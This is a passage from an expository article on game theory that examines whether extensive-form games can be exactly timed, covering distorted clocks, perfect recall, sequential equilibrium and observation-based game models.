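*Time Structure in Infinite Extensive Games* (Luckraz 2026) relaxes the timing condition in a similar way. Two information sets may share a time if each can come before the other, but games with longer cycles still fail the condition. This does not quite match what an organiser can do with simultaneous questions. The relaxed condition lets the two players in the conditional game share a time, although the organiser needs one player's answer before he can decide whether to ask the other. The game with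 Ann, Bob and Carol still fails because its cycle has three steps, although the organiser could question both members of the chosen pair together.

Making moves simultaneous may also affect how people play. In *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play*, Capra, Holt and Lin (2025) had pairs of subjects each claim an amount between 4 and 8, with the lower claimant getting a reward at the other's expense. Neither saw the other's claim, but 37% of those who knew they were moving first chose the equilibrium claim, compared with 15% of those who knew they were moving second. The order made no difference in a second game, which was about trust. Nobody in the guessing game knows her position, so these results give little reason to expect an effect there.

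### Clocks that run fast or slow

Jakobsen and colleagues also consider players with unreliable clocks. They let the organiser decide, within limits, how long each wait feels to a player. If t units pass between two of her moves, the wait can feel like anything from l(t) to u(t), where l(t) ≤ t ≤ u(t). The organiser must still leave at least one real unit between moves. The timing is exact if the times a player perceives have the same distribution at every node in an information set.

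These limits apply only to waits between a player's own moves, so the model also covers players who do not know when the game began. Not knowing this is enough to make the guessing game playable. If each player has only a stopwatch that starts when the organiser comes to her, it shows zero whether she is first or second, so she cannot tell which she is.

A player who moves twice can still learn something from a stopwatch. For the last section's six-move game, with the order 2-3-3-1-1-2, the proof that some runs must be exponentially long used only the lengths of the waits, so the result still holds when players have accurate stopwatches.

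If the organiser can make any wait feel anywhere from half to twice its real length, he can run this game exactly in a few minutes. He leaves one minute between moves by different players and makes numbers 1 and 3 wait 1.5 minutes each. Number 2 then waits 1 + 1.5 + 1 + 1.5 + 1 = 6 minutes. He doubles the short waits and halves the long one, so all three feel like 3 minutes.

This trick fails if more short waits fit inside the long one. If there are eight, one after another, the shortest lasts at most an eighth of the long wait. Even if it feels twice as long as it is, it feels like at most a quarter of the long wait's real length, while the long wait always feels like at least half.

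Approximate timing also requires very long runs here. The base-2 logarithm of the long wait exceeds the average logarithm of the short waits by at least 3, because there are eight short waits. Distorting the clocks can reduce this difference by at most 2, 1 from each side, which leaves at least 1. If no run lasts longer than 2^L minutes, the logarithms of the perceived waits lie between −1 and L + 1, so a distance of ε can account for an average difference of at most ε(L + 2). To account for the remaining difference of 1 with ε = 0.01, L must be at least 98, so some runs must last at least 2^98 minutes.

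Jakobsen and colleagues proved a much stronger result for any fixed limit on the distortion. Suppose a wait can feel between 1/c and c times as long as it is, where c is a whole number. For every height r, there is a game with 16(2c⁴ + r) + 11 players in which, once ε is small enough, every ε-timing has runs at least as long as a power tower of r 2s with 1/ε on top. For c = 2 and r = 2, the game has 555 players, whereas their construction for accurate clocks needs 35. The extra players force the gaps between moves to grow or shrink so quickly that distorting the clocks cannot change which of two important waits feels longer.

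Jakobsen and colleagues proved, however, that every game can have an exact timing if the possible distortion grows without limit, meaning that u(t)/l(t) goes to infinity as t does. Like their proof for random times, this one requires perfect recall.

Suppose, for example, that a wait of t minutes can feel as short as √t minutes but never longer than t. The construction has three steps:

1. Let M be the largest number of nodes on any path. In the six-move game M is 8, counting the chance node and the ending.
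2. Find a spacing t₀ such that M × l(Mt₀) is at most u(t₀), and leave t₀ minutes between successive nodes. Here t₀ = 512 works, because 8 × √4,096 = 512.
3. Make each player's clock advance by l(Mt₀) minutes from one of her moves to the next, however long she really waits. Here that is √4,096 = 64 minutes.

The limits allow this. Every wait between two of a player's moves is shorter than 4,096 minutes, so it can feel as short as 64 minutes. It also lasts at least 512 minutes, so it can feel as long as 8 × 64 minutes, which is more than the construction requires. A player sees 64 on her clock at her first move and 128 at her second, whatever number she has. The game takes about two and a half days.

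Jakobsen and colleagues suggest that controlling the environment might distort a person's or a computer's perception of time. An operator who can pause a program and reset its clock could make any wait undetectable to the program. They also remark that if players could not feel acceleration, the organiser could use relativity's twin paradox, in which a traveller ages less than a twin who stays at home, to give exact timings to some games that otherwise have none. But according to *Games in Minkowski Spacetime* (2020), only some games with imperfect information have a natural interpretation as decisions at points in space and time.

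A clock can also be too coarse to be useful. If watches show only whole minutes and each move takes a second, the organiser can start just after the minute changes and finish a short game before it changes again. The minimum gap between moves therefore matters only if players can notice how long a move takes. Neither theorem covers such watches, because they can hide a short wait entirely but cannot distort a long one by much.

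### Players with no sense of time

If the players have no sense of time, the organiser can run any finite game with perfect recall exactly as its tree specifies. He calls for the moves in the tree's order, at any pace, and tells each player which information set she has reached.

Such a player knows only her experience, meaning what he has told her and what she has done. With perfect recall, her experience is the same at every node in her current information set, so it cannot help her tell those nodes apart. A player's experience always ends with the information set she is in, so it is different at every node outside that set, and she therefore knows exactly what the tree allows her to know.

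In the six-move game, for example, a player at her second move remembers one earlier move but has no idea how long she waited.

She can still reason about the other players. Suppose in the conditional game she expects her opponent to answer "first" only half the time. When she is first, the organiser always offers her a bet, but when she is second, he offers one only half the time. So she should assign probability 2/3 to being first. This inference is consistent with the tree because it depends only on the rules and her opponent's strategy.

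Halpern's formal definition of perfect recall allows for players who remember everything they have learned without knowing how long it took. Under this definition, a player's record lists the states of knowledge she has passed through but leaves out immediate repetitions, so staying in one state for three rounds leaves the same record as staying there for one.

*Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* makes the opposite assumption in its standard model. Every player observes something whenever the state of the game changes, even if only that time has passed, so she can always count the steps. The paper notes that without this assumption, the model could also represent games without exact timing.

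A poor sense of time is not enough to make an exact timing possible. Suppose a player can judge a wait only to within a factor of ten. If 101 short waits fit one after another inside a long one, the shortest lasts at most 1/101 of the long wait, so it feels like at most 10/101 of the long wait's real length. The long wait always feels like at least a tenth of its real length, which is slightly more, so she can still tell the two apart.

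## Timeability as a condition on games

Jakobsen and colleagues encourage theorists to consider studying only exactly timeable games, much as they already restrict themselves to games with perfect recall. This would exclude games that no schedule can implement. They argue that a game without an exact timing "cannot model any real world strategic situation". Their theorem supports this only for players who have accurate clocks and know when the game began. People who don't know when it began can play the guessing game exactly as drawn.

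### How players stopped counting moves

Game theory had a condition of this kind from the start. According to Battigalli and Generoso, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern required in their 1944 book that all the nodes in an information set have the same number of moves before them, so players always knew how many moves had been made. They did not require perfect recall. In 1953, Kuhn dropped the requirement about the number of moves and gave the first definition of perfect recall, though his framework still ruled out absent-mindedness.

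Kuhn's definition allows some playable games that the 1944 rule excludes. One is Selten's horse, named after Reinhard Selten and the shape of its diagram. Player 1 either gives the move directly to Player 3 or passes to Player 2. Player 2 then either ends the game or gives the move to Player 3, who does not know which of the others chose her. The 1944 rule excludes this tree because one of Player 3's nodes comes after one move and the other after two. The game is still easy to play, because the organiser can wait a minute before telling Player 3 that it is her turn if Player 1 chooses her directly.

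Kuhn's change also allowed the guessing game, where waiting cannot hide the order of moves from both players. Exact timeability is a compromise, since it allows the horse but not the guessing game.

| Game | Allowed by the 1944 rule | Allowed by Kuhn's framework | Perfect recall | Exactly timeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Selten's horse | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
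| Left-right game | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coin-guessing game | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Absent-minded driver | No | No | No | No |

Game theory as formulated in 1944 allowed players to forget what they had done, but required them to know how many moves had come before. Theorists who assume only perfect recall instead require players to remember their own actions, though those players may not know how many moves have been made.

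### Messages, memories and clocks

Battigalli and Generoso's proposal to describe the rules and the players' memories separately helps to explain how time came to be left out. In one of their examples, a player knows that somebody has just gone left, but not who. His information set is the same whether he was never told who it was or was told and forgot.

They also describe the absent-minded driver this way. At each intersection he gets the same message, that he is at an intersection. If he remembered everything, he would know at the second intersection that he had already received this message and driven on. He is absent-minded because he remembers only the latest message.

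In the simplest version of Battigalli and Generoso's model, every player gets a message after every move and can therefore count the moves. This does not work for Selten's horse as drawn. If Player 3 got a message telling her to wait while Player 2 moved, she would have to forget it by the time her own turn came. Battigalli and Generoso therefore allow some players to get no message after some moves. They then prove that every finite game with perfect recall can arise from some flow of messages to players with perfect memories.

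This result covers the guessing game because, in the model, players learn nothing from silence. But a player with a watch can learn from how long the silence lasts. Battigalli and Generoso do not include clocks among the personal traits they describe, but a clock would fit there as naturally as a memory does. Whether people can play a given game tree would then depend on the rules, their memories and their sense of time.

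### Beliefs after an unexpected move

Weibull wanted information sets to be ordered for a different reason. According to Jakobsen and colleagues, he argued in his 2009 lecture notes that games with "chronologically ordered" information sets, which are the exactly timeable ones, are the natural setting for sequential equilibrium. This solution concept, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, requires players to act sensibly even in situations that should never arise if everyone follows the equilibrium.

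As Bonanno explains, a sequential equilibrium consists of a behavioural strategy for each player and a system of beliefs, which assigns each node a probability within its information set. The strategies must be sequentially rational, meaning that each player's strategy is optimal at every one of her information sets, given her beliefs and the other players' strategies. The beliefs must also be consistent with the strategies.

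Consistency is simple when the strategies lead to an information set with positive probability, because Bayes' rule then gives the beliefs. The rule does not apply when that probability is zero. Suppose that two guards, Ann and Bob, sit in separate rooms, each with a button. An inspector comes if at least one of them presses, but she does not learn who did. In equilibrium, neither guard presses. If she is called anyway, she cannot use Bayes' rule to work out who pressed, because she would have to divide by the probability of a call, which is zero.

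Kreps and Wilson solve this by imagining that players make occasional mistakes. If each guard presses with probability 0.01, the probability that only Ann presses is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The probability that only Bob presses is the same, and the probability that both press is 0.0001. After a call, the inspector should therefore assign a probability of 49.7% to Ann alone, 49.7% to Bob alone, and 0.5% to both. As the mistakes become rarer, these probabilities approach 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Beliefs that are limits of this kind count as consistent.

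A single hypothesis about the strategies the other players have used cannot always explain such beliefs, contrary to another claim by Kreps and Wilson. *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987) gives a counterexample, and the inspector's beliefs are another. Suppose Ann presses with probability x and Bob with probability y. If the inspector thinks that Ann alone and Bob alone are equally likely to have pressed, then x(1 − y) = y(1 − x), so x = y. If she is also sure that they did not both press, then xy = 0. Both probabilities must therefore be zero, but then no call would ever come.

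This game has an exact timing, with Ann moving at minute 1, Bob at minute 2 and the inspector at minute 3. Kreps and Wilson's claim would therefore still fail if it were restricted to timeable games.

### A move that is both earlier and later

Kreps and Ramey also found a problem that does depend on the order of information sets. Sequential rationality assumes that nobody will deviate from the equilibrium again. Even when a single hypothesis explains a player's beliefs, that hypothesis may contradict this assumption. According to Jakobsen and colleagues, in the only sequential equilibrium of Kreps and Ramey's example, a player responds optimally to strategies that are inconsistent with her own beliefs.

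A change to the guards' game produces the same kind of conflict. A coin toss now decides which guard acts first:

- After tails, Bob decides whether to press. If he does, the inspector comes and makes a decision, and the game ends.
- After heads, Ann decides whether to press. If she does, the inspector comes and makes a decision, and then Bob decides whether to press.

If the guard who acts first does not press, the game ends. The inspector does not know who called her, and Bob does not know whether she has already come.

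Suppose again that neither guard presses in equilibrium, and that both are equally likely to press by mistake. When a call comes, the inspector thinks Ann and Bob are equally likely to have made it. To explain a call from Bob, she must suppose that he sometimes presses. But if Ann called, Bob has yet to move, and sequential rationality requires her to assume that he will certainly not press. Bob cannot tell the two situations apart, so he must press with the same probability in both.

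The conflict arises because Bob's information set comes before the inspector's if the coin lands tails and after hers if it lands heads. This cannot happen in an exactly timeable game, where each information set has a single time. The inspector could then revise her opinion of what Bob did before her visit without changing what she expects him to do afterwards. Jakobsen and colleagues state that such examples work only because the information sets have no order, which is why Weibull would exclude them.

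This argument for timeability is weaker than the one about clocks, because the inspector can make the contradiction as small as she likes. If both guards press with probability one in a million, she still thinks each is equally likely to have called her, and she is almost right to assume that Bob will not press later. The same is true of every sequential equilibrium, because consistent beliefs are defined as limits of beliefs derived from strategies that approach the equilibrium.

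Theorists can also change what counts as an explanation. Kreps and Ramey point out that both problems disappear if a player may divide her belief between several hypotheses. The inspector could give probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that only Ann presses and 1/2 to the hypothesis that only Bob does. This explains her beliefs in both versions of the game. In the second version, Ann's call rules out the hypothesis that only Bob presses, so the inspector can expect Bob not to press.

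The drawback is that she now believes the guards' choices are correlated, although the guards cannot communicate. Kreps and Ramey warn that once theorists allow this correlation, other kinds may seem just as reasonable, including some that sequential equilibrium forbids.

Weibull had earlier tried to change the solution concept rather than the class of games. *On Self-Enforcement in Extensive-Form Games* (Weibull, 1992) proposed that each player's strategy should be at least locally optimal under some hypothesis about how everyone behaves. The hypothesis must match the proposed strategies, at least approximately, wherever the player has no evidence that anyone has deviated.

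Watson's *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (2025) describes a player's belief as a probability distribution over everyone's complete strategies, so the belief covers both how she reached her information set and what will happen next. Watson notes that the usual description treats a player's expectations about the future as independent of what she has observed about the past. This independence is hard to justify in the second version of the guards' game, because Bob follows the same rule before and after the inspector's visit.

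It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Bonanno calls sequential equilibrium the most widely used solution concept for extensive-form games in economics and applied game theory. According to Watson, however, practitioners rarely use it, partly because constructing suitable sequences of mistakes is laborious. Most prefer perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which puts conditions on beliefs directly.

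### Games built from observations

Some computer scientists have built timeability into their models. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, describes imperfect recall and the lack of an exact timing as unrealistic properties that the standard model allows. Schmid worked on DeepStack, the first program to beat professional players at no-limit Texas hold'em, and his main complaint about game trees is that they leave out too much information. A tree records a player's knowledge only at her own turns. DeepStack computes its strategy during play, so it must also account for what its opponent may know at that moment and what both players have seen.

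Schmid and his co-authors therefore developed factored-observation stochastic games, in which the players' actions move the world from one state to another. After every change, each player receives an observation with a private part and a public part. In Kuhn poker, a player's own card is a private observation and a bet is a public one. A player's knowledge is the list of everything she has observed and done.

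An analyst can turn such a game into a tree by writing out every possible history and putting two histories in the same information set if the player has the same list in both. The tree has perfect recall because each list contains all the earlier ones. The lists also get longer with every change in the world, so identical lists must come from histories of the same length. The tree therefore has an exact timing.

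Conversely, *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* proves that every game with perfect recall and an exact timing can arise in this way, if necessary after adding dummy nodes. The paper argues that nothing of value is missing, because no game that people play in the real world has imperfect recall or lacks an exact timing. It concedes that letting players miss some changes in the world might be more natural, but its model excludes this for convenience, because it would complicate the related concepts.

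### Timeability with forgetful players

Carminati and colleagues assume timeability throughout their work on team games. They cannot assume perfect recall because they treat each team as one forgetful player, who can forget cards and actions even in a timeable game.

Their narrower definition of timeability in effect restores the 1944 rule. Selten's horse does not satisfy it, but adding one dummy node on the branch that leads directly from Player 1 to Player 3 puts both of Player 3's nodes at the same depth.

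Dummy nodes enlarge a tree at most quadratically, because a tree with n nodes never needs more than n different times. Each node therefore needs fewer than n dummy nodes before it, and the whole tree needs fewer than n².

### New theorems and algorithms

Jakobsen and colleagues left open whether timeability would lead to new theorems or faster algorithms, as perfect recall did. They thought untimeable games might have been an unnecessary obstacle to some results.

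The theorem about observation-based games describes exactly which trees such models can produce and lets researchers transfer methods between game theory and reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error. Carminati and colleagues developed their method of converting games with forgetting for use on timeable games. But neither result shows that timeability makes a hard problem easy. The main benefits of perfect recall, such as being able to solve two-player zero-sum games quickly, do not depend on an exact timing.

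Timeability makes it easier to divide a game into stages. In an exactly timeable game, an analyst can cut the tree at any moment, and every information set will lie entirely before or entirely after the cut. In the guessing game, a cut between the first and second moves splits each player's information set. This matters most for programs that solve a large game one piece at a time.

### What theorists would lose

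If theorists required an exact timing, they could still study any situation that players with clocks can face, because they could include the clock in the game tree. In the construction Jakobsen and colleagues describe, chance first draws one of the possible schedules, and each player's information sets then include the times she has seen. The new tree always has an exact timing, since all the nodes in an information set share the same time.

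In the guessing game with a random start between minutes 1 and 100, the chance move has 200 possible outcomes, one for each combination of coin toss and starting time. Each outcome leads to three decision nodes, so the tree has 600, and each player has 101 information sets, one for each minute at which the organiser might come. The original tree has only six decision nodes and one information set for each player.

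The small tree understates a player's chance of guessing correctly by half a percentage point, but it is much easier to understand. Suppose a charity telephones two donors in random order, and neither knows whether the other has already been called. Both own watches but know only roughly when the campaign began. Modeling this with a single information set for each donor is a reasonable simplification, but a strict rule of timeability would forbid it.

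The same defence fails for the six-move game with the order 2-3-3-1-1-2. If its players have accurate clocks, a timing with ε = 0.01 requires some runs to last millions of years, so the original tree does not approximate anything they could play. The cycle test rejects both games, so it does not distinguish between them.

It therefore seems better to ask for an exact timing by default, and to accept a game without one if its author can name a schedule that fits into the time available and leaks little information. We don't know how often such a schedule exists. Jakobsen and colleagues ask whether an organiser can approximately time any natural families of games within reasonable limits, and their general method gives only enormous upper bounds on the time needed.
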